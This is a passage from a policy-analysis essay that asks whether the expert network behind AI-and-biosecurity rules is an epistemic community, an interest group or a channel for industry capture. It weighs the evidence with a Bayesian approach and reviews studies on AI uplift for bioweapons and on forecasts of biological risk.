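This makes cultural capture very hard to demonstrate, because officials who have adopted an industry's outlook may behave just like officials who were persuaded by good arguments. Carpenter and Moss would still require evidence that the resulting policy harmed the public and that companies deliberately set out to shape opinion for their own benefit, and social ties between officials and companies don't establish either.

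Information capture depends on how officials collect evidence. An American agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, argued in 2010 that well-resourced participants can exploit this duty by submitting so much technical material that other groups can't keep up and officials struggle to assess it. The volume can give them an advantage even if every document is accurate.

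*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information for signs of information capture. If companies were using evidence to dominate the process, the researchers expected them to cite a lot of it. Instead, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The researchers conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence of information capture.

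Their result is less damaging to Wagner's idea than it appears, because she was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. The researchers also left out reports attached to the comments, and they couldn't trace the effect on policy because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule. A citation by the agency would not have shown influence either. The researchers describe Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

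A smaller finding in the same study is more relevant to expert networks. Of all citations to a commenter's own work, 55 per cent came from 38 commenters: thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions. So non-profits and universities can also fill the public record with their own research. Whether that misleads officials depends on how good the research is and whether anyone independent has checked it.

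### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how moralists and profiteers can support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet or approve of each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could support those politicians quietly.

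The bootleggers' profits made the Baptists' argument for the ban no better or worse, although the story is often used to discredit the Baptists. The Baptists' sincerity also doesn't show that the bootleggers had no influence. Yandle's idea adds to capture theory by explaining how a rule can have both a moral case and a commercial beneficiary, and why such a rule may pass when neither group could have won alone.

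The groups usually want different provisions, so a law's details can reveal more than its title. Baptists, for example, would have liked the police to arrest bootleggers. In the invented testing example, safety experts want tests that identify dangerous models, while the large developer gains from tests that its rivals can't afford. If the government paid for the tests, the developer would lose that advantage and the experts would lose nothing. If the experts joined the developer in opposing such a proposal without a safety reason, that would be a sign that they had begun to serve the developer's interests.

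### Studies of capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* lists three good reasons to suspect that AI policy is vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Researchers have tried to find out how companies use these advantages.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, and five were researchers. The other ten interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each expert looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

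| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
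| Media capture | Shaping what journalists report | 7 |

Most of the experts feared corrosive capture, in which companies obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI rules to limit competition, and two of them doubted that it was a serious concern. One thought AI firms weren't yet pursuing it because they first had to make their products commercially successful. The other considered such barriers irrelevant to companies that spend billions of dollars on training a model. For a developer with a billion-dollar training run, the hypothetical testing duty would add only 1 per cent to the cost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper sceptical of central AI regulation, also states that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

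Although the experts worried about how much influence industry had, most did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. They disagreed about what the policy should achieve. Together they named 14 goals in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Without some agreement on the goals, they could hardly have agreed on whether a policy had moved away from those goals.

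The table records the opinions of people who compete with companies for officials' attention about which channels are in use. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly for convenience, so 15 out of 17 isn't an estimate of what AI policy experts in general think. The interviews took place before any rules for general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The lead author was also a fellow at RAND, which paid for the work with gifts from its supporters and is itself part of the biosecurity expert network. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, but the study covers only corporate influence, so it can't show whether non-profits and foundations use the same channels.

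*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and drew on earlier research to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The list includes lobbying, the revolving door between government and industry, sponsorship of research, exaggerated claims about technology and disregard for existing laws. The researchers then labelled the mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

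How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on who had selected the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. Labelling the articles also required much judgement. Two people read each article independently, and before discussing their differences they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion corrected oversights and settled disputes, but other readers might well have settled them differently.

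A more basic problem is that some of these mechanisms aren't evidence of capture on their own. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a company's violation of copyright law is evidence of capture only if officials then fail to enforce the law because of something the industry did. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affect regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs evidence of effects, which they didn't collect.

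News reports mostly cover what is public, such as speeches, lawsuits and announced appointments. Interviewees can describe private meetings, but only from memory and from one side. Neither source shows what a rule would have said if the company had not tried to influence it. To estimate that, a researcher would need successive drafts of the rule, dated records of the company's contacts with officials, and ideally a comparable case in which the company didn't intervene. The two studies help show where to look for capture, but they are not evidence that it has happened in biosecurity policy.

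### Experts paid by philanthropists

A non-profit that advises on DNA screening is not part of the regulated industry. It doesn't sell DNA, and NSTM-6 puts its duties on suppliers and on the laboratories that take federal money. For rules on testing AI models, the regulated industry would be the developers. So even if a network funded by philanthropists had dictated one of these policies, and the policy were bad, that would not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It could be capture only under a wider definition, such as Dal Bó's broad one.

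Carpenter and Moss use "regulated industry" partly as shorthand, and accept that unions or activists might also capture a regulator, because such groups may value safety or the environment more than the public does. The same could be true of people who give unusual priority to preventing catastrophes. If they persuaded a government to spend far more on rare disasters than an informed public would want, taxpayers and laboratories would bear the cost, just as they would if a company had arranged it. These people could also use the same channels as companies, including research funding, personal ties and prestige, so a study limited to companies would miss this kind of capture.

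One objection to widening the definition is that it would soon cover almost any successful campaign. Doctors who persuaded a government to restrict smoking would have captured it if they valued health more than the average voter did. A researcher can also use profit to identify a company's interest without asking what the company believes, whereas a campaigner's main interest is usually to see his or her idea of the public good put into practice. To show that policy had moved from the public interest towards the campaigner's, a critic would first have to show that the campaigner was wrong about the public good, which means arguing about the policy itself. The wider definition would also cover critics of industry. Birhane's laboratory, for example, also wants to change policy and lists several philanthropic funders, including the MacArthur Foundation.

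The objection about interests is strong but not decisive, because experts also have ordinary interests. They need grants, want influential jobs and benefit when their subject rises on the political agenda, and a researcher can look for all of these. The narrow definition is still better here. Haas's term "interest group" already describes people who pursue ideological aims whether or not the evidence supports them, so a critic can make that charge against the network without calling it capture. Anyone who prefers the wider definition should have to meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements and specify the interest the network served.

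Even under a narrow definition of capture, the network can still be suspected, because companies can work through other people. Wei and colleagues use the term "indirect capture" for cases where a company influences academics, think tanks or private testing groups, who in turn influence officials. A critic who alleges indirect capture has to show that the company changed the experts' advice, that officials acted on it, and that the public was worse off as a result. A company's grant to a testing group is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove any of these things.

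## What each account predicts for AI biosecurity

A company's grant to a testing group may look like a bribe to someone who distrusts the biosecurity expert network and like ordinary research funding to someone who trusts it. Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that what people regard as capture depends on their definition, their values and what they assume would have happened otherwise. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that people who don't get what they want from a regulatory process are more likely than those who do to call it captured.

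One safeguard is to write down what each account predicts before weighing the evidence. The table lists these predictions for three pure cases: an epistemic community whose advice follows its causal beliefs, an interest group that sticks to its cause regardless of the evidence, and companies that shape the rules to suit themselves, directly or through experts.

| What to look at | Epistemic community | Interest group | Industry capture |
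|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among qualified experts | They agree on the causes, including those with no ties to the network | Members agree on the policy, but outside experts dispute the causes | No firm prediction |
| Response to results that contradict the group's claims | Members revise or drop the advice | Members keep the advice and find new reasons for it | Experts accept results that suit companies and dispute the rest |
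| Effect of funders' aims on advice | Advice stays the same when funders' aims change | Advice follows the cause that members and donors share | Advice moves towards the paying companies' interests |
| Positions taken when companies object | Members hold firm unless the objection contains new evidence | Members hold firm unless a compromise helps the cause | Experts soften their position or go quiet |
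| Who bears the cost of the rules adopted | Whoever can reduce the risk, including leading companies | People outside the group | Smaller rivals, customers or the public |
| Whether advice survives a change of government | Yes, until a crisis discredits it | Only while the group has allies in power | Yes, while companies keep their influence |

### The reasoning behind each row

Agreement inside the network is weak evidence that it is an epistemic community, because any campaign can recruit people who already agree with it. Better evidence would come from virologists and arms control scholars who take no money from the network's funders and have no part in its projects. The network looks more like an epistemic community if these outsiders give much the same account of how AI changes the risk, and more like an interest group if they support the policy but dispute the account. Neither result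 is much evidence about industry capture, since companies can shape a rule in their favor whether or not the experts agree.

A group's response to contrary results is the best way to tell whether it is an epistemic community or an interest group, because this test applies Haas's withdrawal criterion directly. In one case Haas mentions, research on international commodity agreements led to a consensus that cooperation would bring the countries no joint gains, and their efforts to coordinate collapsed. An interest group in the same position would have looked for another reason to cooperate. An expert who concedes that a strong study "raises questions" but asks for exactly the same rule has not revised their position.

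Industry capture complicates this test. A study that finds little danger helps companies that want weaker rules, so experts influenced by those companies would accept it quickly, as an honest epistemic community might. Telling the two groups apart would require seeing how the same experts treat an alarming result.

Funders usually support people they agree with, so every account predicts a match between a donor's aims and an expert's advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people whose genuine convictions happen to suit them instead of paying anyone to change sides. The timing of any change in advice is more informative. Haas expects shared beliefs to outweigh career and political pressure, so an epistemic community's advice shouldn't change when its donors' priorities do. Advice that moved towards a company's commercial interests soon after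 a grant would support the capture account, while advice that followed a philanthropist's change of cause would support the interest group account. An expert who held the same view before and after the money arrived could belong to either an epistemic community or an interest group.

How experts respond to company objections can distinguish industry capture from the other two accounts, but not those two from each other, since a sincere scientist and a committed campaigner would both have reason to keep their position. Public statements are a poor guide to what companies object to. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. An expert who changes position after a company complains isn't necessarily captured, because the company may have shared information about its systems that outsiders didn't have. In that case, the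 expert should be able to point to the new information.

A rule that falls hardest on small firms, like the hypothetical testing duty, is only slight evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss criticise the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas for calling American workplace safety and environmental rules a "predatory device" on such evidence. A heavy burden on the leading companies is better evidence against capture, because companies that controlled the rule would have tried to avoid it. The costs a rule imposes on companies can't distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group, because both may be equally willing to impose them.

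Whether a rule survives a change of government barely helps distinguish between the accounts. Haas expects a group of experts, once established, to keep its position until a later crisis calls its advice into question. Institutions also reuse old rules out of habit. In the 1970s, Norway's oil ministry applied its earlier safety regulations for oil tankers to offshore rigs. Companies with allies in both parties could also preserve a rule. Survival would be more informative if a new government that was hostile to its predecessor's policies examined the evidence again and reached the same conclusion.

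Placing allies in government, which people often cite against the network, fits all three accounts. Epistemic communities gain lasting influence through official posts, interest groups want sympathetic officials, and companies hire from government and send people into it. An appointment shows that a group had access, but not how it used that access.

### How much one observation should count

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain how to use it when researchers want to find the best explanation for a single political event. For two rival accounts, A and B, it has a simple form:

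new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if A is true ÷ probability of the observation if B is true)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks the network is equally likely to be an epistemic community or an interest group, so the odds are 1 to 1. The experts then withdraw a proposal after a contrary study. If an epistemic community would do this with a probability of 0.6 and an interest group with a probability of 0.2, the withdrawal raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent probability that the network is an epistemic community. A sceptic who started at 1 to 4 would move to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent, and would still lean towards the interest group account, though much less than before.

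Suppose a member of the network takes a government job, and that the probability of this is 0.5 if the network is an epistemic community and 0.6 if it is an interest group. The ratio is about 0.83, so someone who began at even odds would become slightly less confident that the network is an epistemic community, going from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. Ten such appointments would multiply the odds by about 0.16, a substantial change, but only if each was independent of the others. If one fellowship programme placed all ten people, the appointments are closer to one observation. Fairfield and Charman therefore ask researchers to judge each new piece of evidence in light of what they have already counted.

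They also insist on comparing a favoured account with specific rivals, instead of asking only whether it is true. In their example, the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it.

Expert support for a rule that companies oppose is good evidence against industry capture, but it does not distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. If the three accounts start out equally likely, and the probability of such support is 0.6 for an epistemic community, 0.6 for an interest group and 0.2 for capture, then observing it lowers the probability of capture to about 14 per cent and raises the other two to about 43 per cent each. The support also does not show that the experts have the science right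 or would follow it if it changed.

Nobody has real figures for these probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman warn that any numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. They suggest starting with equal odds or reporting only the ratio, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds. The approach is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who disagree about the network may find that they started from different odds, or that they differ only on how likely an interest group is to withdraw a proposal. Evidence about other interest groups could help settle the second dispute.

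### Why more than one account can be true

The columns of the table describe pure cases, and a real network may fit parts of each. Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", and the same is true of expertise.

Sincere experts can still form a biased group if funders select them. In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, 30 think chatbots greatly increase the risk of a biological attack and 70 don't. A foundation worried about that risk pays 20 of the 30 to work on policy full-time. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, and each of the 20 may be ready to give up the belief if the evidence goes against it. Yet every full-time adviser now holds a view that most of the field doesn't share, and officials who consult only these advisers will think the field is united. The advisers individually behave like members of an epistemic community,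 but the foundation's choice gives its cause the kind of advantage an interest group would seek.

Companies may back sound advice because it suits them. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want a rule that codifies what they already do, since it costs them little and makes their competitors catch up. If that practice is a good safety test, the experts were right to recommend it, and the companies still gain from the rule.

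This overlap complicates the use of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply when only one account can be true. Fairfield and Charman discuss presidents who broke promises to protect domestic industries, perhaps to serve voters and perhaps for private gain. They replace those two motives with five mutually exclusive hypotheses, ranging from mainly one motive, through an equal mixture, to mainly the other. They admit that this requires defining the difference between "predominantly" and "mostly".

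For the biosecurity network, it may be easier to ask separately whether these experts would have given the same advice without these funders, and whether the government would have adopted it without the companies' support. A yes to the first question and a no to the second would mean the experts were independent but needed commercial allies to win. The reverse would mean the funders shaped the advice and the companies made little difference. The answers may vary by policy, since screening DNA orders and testing chatbots rest on different evidence and impose costs on different companies.

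### Two predictions about future events

The first prediction concerns a large null trial, meaning one that finds no effect. Suppose researchers randomly assign people without laboratory training to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best current AI models. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and 20 per cent of each group succeeds. The trial would need about 500 people in each group to rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, an improvement of more than five percentage points. Experts could fairly object that a much smaller trial might have missed a real effect.

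If the network is an epistemic community, its members should, within about a year, lower their published estimates of how much these models help novices. They should also withdraw or narrow any proposal that depends on the higher estimates. They could still support DNA screening, which has other justifications, and could argue that later models may be more dangerous, provided they say what result would change their minds. An interest group would keep all its proposals and shift its argument to future models or biological design tools without new evidence about either. Under industry capture, companies and the experts they fund would use the trial to oppose mandatory testing in general, including tests for dangers the trial didn't examine, such as help for skilled users.

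The other prediction concerns a binding rule that costs leading companies money. Suppose a legislature requires the largest AI developers to pay for independent biological safety tests and to delay any model that fails. The charge rises with revenue, so the rule doesn't shut out small competitors, and the tests go beyond what the companies already do. An epistemic community should support the rule if its members had already said such measures would reduce the risk, even if the companies object. An interest group would probably support it too. Under industry capture, experts with company funding would raise new objections or recommend a voluntary scheme, or the rule would pass with exemptions that spared the leading companies most of the cost.

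Comparing experts whose organisations take company money with those whose organisations don't would help test for industry capture. Where both groups had asked for such a rule beforehand, capture would become a considerably more likely explanation if only the company-funded experts withdrew their support, and a less likely one if both groups kept supporting it. Company support for the rule would be harder to interpret, because a company may accept an expensive national law to avoid a more expensive set of state laws. The law's cost therefore has to be compared with that of the rules the company would otherwise have faced.

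## Whether the experts shared a settled body of knowledge

Haas expects the members of an epistemic community to share values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence. The biosecurity expert network comes closest to meeting these criteria on values. In an article reprinted in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Jaime Yassif of NTI and two co-authors write about "global catastrophic biological risks", meaning events that could severely damage human civilisation and perhaps threaten its long-term survival. They add that the Johns Hopkins center has its own working definition of the term.

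The AI safety specialists reached a similar priority by another route. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace AI safety to effective altruism, longtermism and research on threats to human survival, according to a summary by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future. Someone can reject both ideas and still want to prevent an engineered pandemic, so the two groups can work together easily. But interest groups also share values, so the experts' beliefs about causes are more useful for telling an expert network from an interest group.

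### The causal chain

The case for rules on AI and biological weapons combines four claims:

- AI models give people dangerous knowledge that they couldn't easily get from the internet.
- Lack of knowledge is what stops most would-be attackers.
- If more people could make a biological weapon, there would be more attacks.
- DNA screening and safeguards on AI models can prevent many of those attacks.

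Most experts now accept some version of the claim that AI supplies useful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which technical and policy experts broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, although some worried more about chatbots and others about design tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, concludes that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise that used to be a natural barrier.

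Peppin, Reuel and colleagues disagreed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). The 13 researchers came from universities, research institutes and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. They reviewed the studies available in late 2024, called them "nascent" and often speculative, and found no good evidence that chatbots helped an attacker more than the internet did. That judgement covered models that are now old, and the researchers left open what later ones might do. Their other objection, that knowledge is only an early step towards an attack, doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

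### The hands-on-skill objection

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed that AI developers remove from their training data the publications most relevant to causing mass death. This would keep models from passing on that information, which would help most if attackers mainly lack written knowledge.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, has long stressed other obstacles. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* introduces her as one of the key voices on how tacit knowledge and organisational problems have held back states and terrorists. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skill includes muscle memory and sense memory, learned from a mentor at the bench. Peppin and colleagues add that an attacker needs equipment, materials and specialist training.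 They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access.

People who test models for dangerous knowledge have answered this objection. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for such tests, accepts that materials and equipment may be the real bottleneck today, but argues that automation and outsourcing may remove it and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past the other obstacles. It also argues that knowledge of deadlier threats raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position. It says the risks from AI might not be transformative, but AI could still erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

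Part of this dispute comes from using "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. The written test that Moulange cited on 80,000 Hours measures troubleshooting, which an experienced virologist could put into words. Olvera's muscle memory is much harder to put into words, and a chatbot can't supply the organisation a weapons programme needs just by answering questions well. A high score on the test is therefore good evidence that one part of the barrier has weakened, but weak evidence about the rest. The argument from automation is a forecast about laboratories, which a chatbot's test scores can't confirm.

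### Whether more people would attack

The claim that attacks will increase as more people become capable of them depends on motives, which biologists have no special training to judge. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Livermore participants thought almost no terrorist organisation intends to use biological weapons. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that the public will quickly connect with their cause, and an outbreak of disease is slow to appear and hard to attribute. Apocalyptic groups might want mass death for its own sake, but the participants considered such groups few and small.

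Yassif and her co-authors begin with a different view of the threat. They quote Lawrence Kerr's remark that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups around the world, and they think it fair to assume that some would readily use biology if they could. They therefore recommend keeping such groups away from materials, equipment and expertise. The number is weak evidence by itself, because a group can have a name and a doctrine without planning to kill anyone.

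The Livermore summary does not settle what has prevented attacks. Its opening list of conclusions states that technical barriers "seem low" and that the near-total absence of biological attacks has no good explanation. Yet the participants expected the whole task to remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups. The height of the barriers matters for AI policy. If they are low and attacks are still rare, attackers probably lack the motive and help from a chatbot would change little, but removing a barrier could matter a lot if they are high.

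*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the yearly probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti, who works at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out the rest of a plot, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He estimates the probability at 0.15 per cent. He estimates that it would rise to about 1 per cent, before any new safeguards, if AI helped many more science graduates do the laboratory work and also helped with planning.

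Some of that increase comes from an assumption about motive. Righetti doubles the share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try an attack, because he reasons that easier attacks attract more attackers. Leaving that share unchanged would cut the higher risk by about two-fifths, based on the rounded figures in his table. He lists rates of radicalisation among the estimates with the weakest evidence.

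### What the forecasts show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then for new estimates in 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained particular abilities. It put the same questions to 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions about world events.

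The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year. In the scenario where AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Their agreement is useful because the institute chose them for their accuracy, not for any connection with biosecurity, although most of them would have had to rely on specialists for the biology.

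The survey also supports the claim that safeguards can reduce the risk. When the experts assumed that AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also assumed strong protections on AI models and compulsory DNA screening. However, those protections required the most advanced models to stay proprietary, so that users couldn't download and alter them. The experts therefore agreed that a demanding package of safeguards would work, but their answers don't show that they thought screening alone would.

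Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk was now about five times the baseline. Yet Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute questioned a different group of 77 forecasters several months later, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The second group may have expected safeguards to work, or thought the test was a poor guide to real attacks. Either way, they did not give the test result the weight that the first group had said it should have.

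A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The question covered accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so some of the gap may come from different views about laboratory safety. Parry and colleagues also mention that experts disagree significantly about how much tacit knowledge matters and how far a novice could get.

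Righetti's review of his own model gives the same impression. He asked six specialists and five superforecasters to estimate each number, and looked for specialists with different published views. The group medians were close to his own, but some participants gave ranges that didn't overlap. Everyone had read a draft with his reasoning, which makes the close medians weaker support for his estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had also recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers to its survey, so some of the same people took part in both exercises.

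### Agreement in committees

Committee reports, unlike surveys, usually don't show readers how far apart people are. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is a consensus report, so its 12 committee members had to agree on one text. Gigi Gronvall came from the older part of the network, but no member worked for RAND, SecureBio or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The other members included a virologist from the University of Michigan, several computer scientists, a senior Microsoft researcher and a bioethicist who runs Google DeepMind's tests of language models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Their agreement is evidence of common ground beyond the network, but the report can't show how confident each member was or which claims they dropped in order to agree.

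The experts at the RAND and NTI workshop in Paris agreed mainly about procedure. According to Attal-Juncqua and colleagues, they wanted measurable indicators of risk and strongly supported "if-then" rules, which tie a specific test result to a response decided in advance. Such rules appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who doubts that a model will ever produce that result can still accept the planned response. The workshop summary also states that scientists and policymakers lacked a comprehensive understanding of how capable the leading models were and how much harm they might enable.

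Specialists disagreed about the threat of bioweapons long before chatbots. In 2015 Crystal Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel in rounds and show the members each other's answers. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes their panel of 59 experts as sharply divided. In many cases the biological scientists thought an attack less likely than other panellists did, and panellists over 50 thought it more likely than younger ones. These differences suggest that the experts' backgrounds, as well as the evidence, influenced their judgements.

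The choice of panel can also make agreement look wider than it is. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, a later Delphi study in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, found some of its biosecurity experts through referrals from other participants and did not recruit AI specialists. Referrals tend to bring in people who already know one another. The study can report what biosecurity experts think about AI, but it can't show whether people who build or test the models agree.

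### Which evidence counts

A community can disagree about causes for a time if its members agree on which tests would settle the matter, but these experts rely on different tests. The newer specialists mainly use benchmarks, trials and forecasts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley works from the history of weapons programmes, and a scholar who thinks programmes fail through poor organisation has little reason to change her mind over a written test. Peppin and colleagues want controlled experiments that resemble real conditions and an analysis of every stage from intention to release.

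Secrecy makes it harder to agree on tests. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that important evidence about attackers, the technical problems they face and AI safety assessments is kept confidential to prevent misuse, and that the law often prohibits direct testing. There are good reasons for these restrictions, but people without access must either trust those who have it or rely on weaker public evidence. Haas doesn't require outsiders to be able to check a community's claims, but many of the people who can't check them here are themselves biosecurity experts.

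The public evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. Three of the four early chatbot studies that Peppin and colleagues list involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Its owner, Rocco Casagrande, was one of the six specialists who reviewed Righetti's model. The same people will turn up repeatedly in a field this small, and nothing suggests that Casagrande's work was poor. Still, any mistaken assumption of his could have influenced several results that seem to confirm each other independently.

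There is one sign that the tests may be converging. After the forecasters in the second survey saw the results of a laboratory trial and one another's answers, their estimates fell within a much narrower range. They seem to have accepted the trial as relevant evidence, even if they drew different conclusions from it.

### How beliefs spread

Ahmed and colleagues describe how people in AI safety come to share an outlook. They studied four places where the community produces and passes on ideas:

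- web forums and career advice, which introduce newcomers to the field's problems and direct them to jobs in it;
- forecasting, which turns beliefs about the future into numbers that others can cite;
- research papers;
- prize competitions, which reward work on questions the sponsors have chosen.

They call the result an epistemic community but use the term more loosely than Haas does, to mean a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They don't claim that the group's beliefs are false. The work appeared in a special issue on the AI industry's power (discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), so its authors and editors also had a view to defend.

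A critic might expect these channels to spread mistakes as efficiently as sound ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes that argument, although the publication gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders. Researchers often post their work online because peer review takes months and the models change quickly. Newcomers to one leading forum have to earn significant trust from existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. The AI professor David Krueger found that some researchers saw no reason to publish in academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that a small group worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as some scientists once did with apes that had learned signs.

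Most of this criticism concerns research on controlling AI systems and applies only partly to biosecurity, though the same channels exist there. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed Moulange on its podcast, and many of the field's best-known numbers come from surveys of forecasters. But Righetti's report went through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, and he thanks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, along with Moulange and Esvelt, for her help. NTI has also published an essay by her. The network's members know their leading critic and consult her, so isolation can't fully explain why they disagree with her.

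### NTI's plan for an epistemic community

In their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif are unusually direct in using Haas's term. They write that NTI wants to support a "cross-disciplinary epistemic community" on how to discourage states from developing biological weapons. They don't expect to create one "solely based on this collection" but hope it will help. The collection followed a November 2023 workshop, held just as governments were starting to write policy on AI and biological weapons.

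NTI therefore didn't think the community it wanted existed yet. Paxton and Yassif contrast the large literature on nuclear deterrence with "limited rigorous discourse" on making biological weapons unattractive. Paxton's own essay argues that specialists lack a well-grounded understanding of why states pursue these weapons or decide against them. The essay is about states, not novices with chatbots, so it doesn't show that experts on AI had no common account of the danger. But motive is also the weakest part of the argument about AI, and NTI, which was near the centre of the network, was saying that research on motive had barely begun.

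Paxton and Yassif quote only the part of Haas's definition about recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge, leaving out shared causal beliefs and standards of evidence. An organisation can bring experts together with workshops and commissioned essays, but it can't give them a common account of causes unless they find the evidence persuasive. To NTI's credit, the collection includes contributors who question popular assumptions, such as the philosopher Alex John London, who examines loose claims about new abilities "emerging" in AI systems.

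On this evidence, the network's knowledge was disputed, though more on some points than others. By early 2026 its members broadly agreed that AI could supply useful biological knowledge, as did many specialists outside the network. Screening DNA orders also had wide support, partly because that policy doesn't depend on what chatbots can do. Two other claims, that knowledge is what attackers lack and that attacks would increase if more people were able to carry them out, had firm support mainly among the newer specialists who test and forecast AI risks. Those specialists come closer to Haas's definition of an epistemic community than the network as a whole, which shared an aim and a few policies but had no settled account of how a better chatbot would lead to an attack.

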